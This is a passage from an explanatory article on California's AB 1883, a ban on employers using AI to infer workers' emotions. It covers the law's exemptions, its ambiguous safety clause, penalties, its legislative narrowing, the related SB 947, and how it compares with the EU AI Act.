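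California exempts aircraft, space, military and national security work only where an employer reasonably needs the tool to comply with a federal law, regulation or binding contract. The clause on safety is harder to interpret. The version that the Assembly committee analysed in April allowed safety tools only if they did not use AI to infer emotions. Under the final text, the ban does not prohibit using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the banned uses. An employer might argue that this permits a program that detects anger to prevent violence, although that reading would greatly weaken the ban.

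The penalty could be trivial or substantial, because the law doesn't define what counts as a single violation. If each of 1,000 monitored workers counted as a separate violation, the maximum would be $500,000. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* reports that Senate amendments removed workers' right to sue, but the final text still mentions an employee recovering the penalty.

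The bill became much narrower in the legislature. The April version also restricted facial recognition and inferences from the way people walk, and it protected independent contractors. Business groups objected that a ban on emotion recognition would affect tools that detect shouting or calls for help, unsafe driving, or inappropriate behaviour towards customers. The committee replied that employers could still use surveillance technology except for a few overly invasive purposes.

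The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) presents the new workplace laws as protection for workers. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that Newsom signed three other workplace laws the same day as AB 1883. One of them, SB 947, bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people, and requires a human to corroborate any decision that relies mainly on such a system. This reduces the effect that an automated score alone can have on a worker, even if AB 1883 doesn't ban the score.

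Under both laws, the call-centre worker still has to sound warm. AB 1883 excludes direct observation by a person, so a supervisor can still listen to her calls and judge her tone, and her callers can still rate her. The law probably also allows a program that counts how often she says "thank you", as Burger King's headsets do, unless the employer uses the count to infer her mood. HR Dive mentions those headsets as a similar use of the technology but doesn't settle whether the law covers them.

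Lawmakers in the EU and California cited doubts about validity as well as privacy. The AI Act's preamble cites serious concerns about the scientific basis of emotion recognition, including its limited reliability and the variation in how people express emotions. It also cites the intrusiveness of these systems and the imbalance of power at work and in education. In California, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the targeted practices "particularly invasive and scientifically questionable", but it gave privacy more weight and supported restricting the tools whether or not they work as advertised. The bill's author, Isaac Bryan, stressed privacy and discrimination. The union federation added that the data might be unreliable and that software might misread cultural differences in expression. The final California law gives none of these reasons, and its only finding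 explains why the rules apply to every city.

If the software improved enough to reliably tell felt warmth from acted warmth, it would answer the objection about validity, but it would also give employers access to feelings that workers had chosen not to show.
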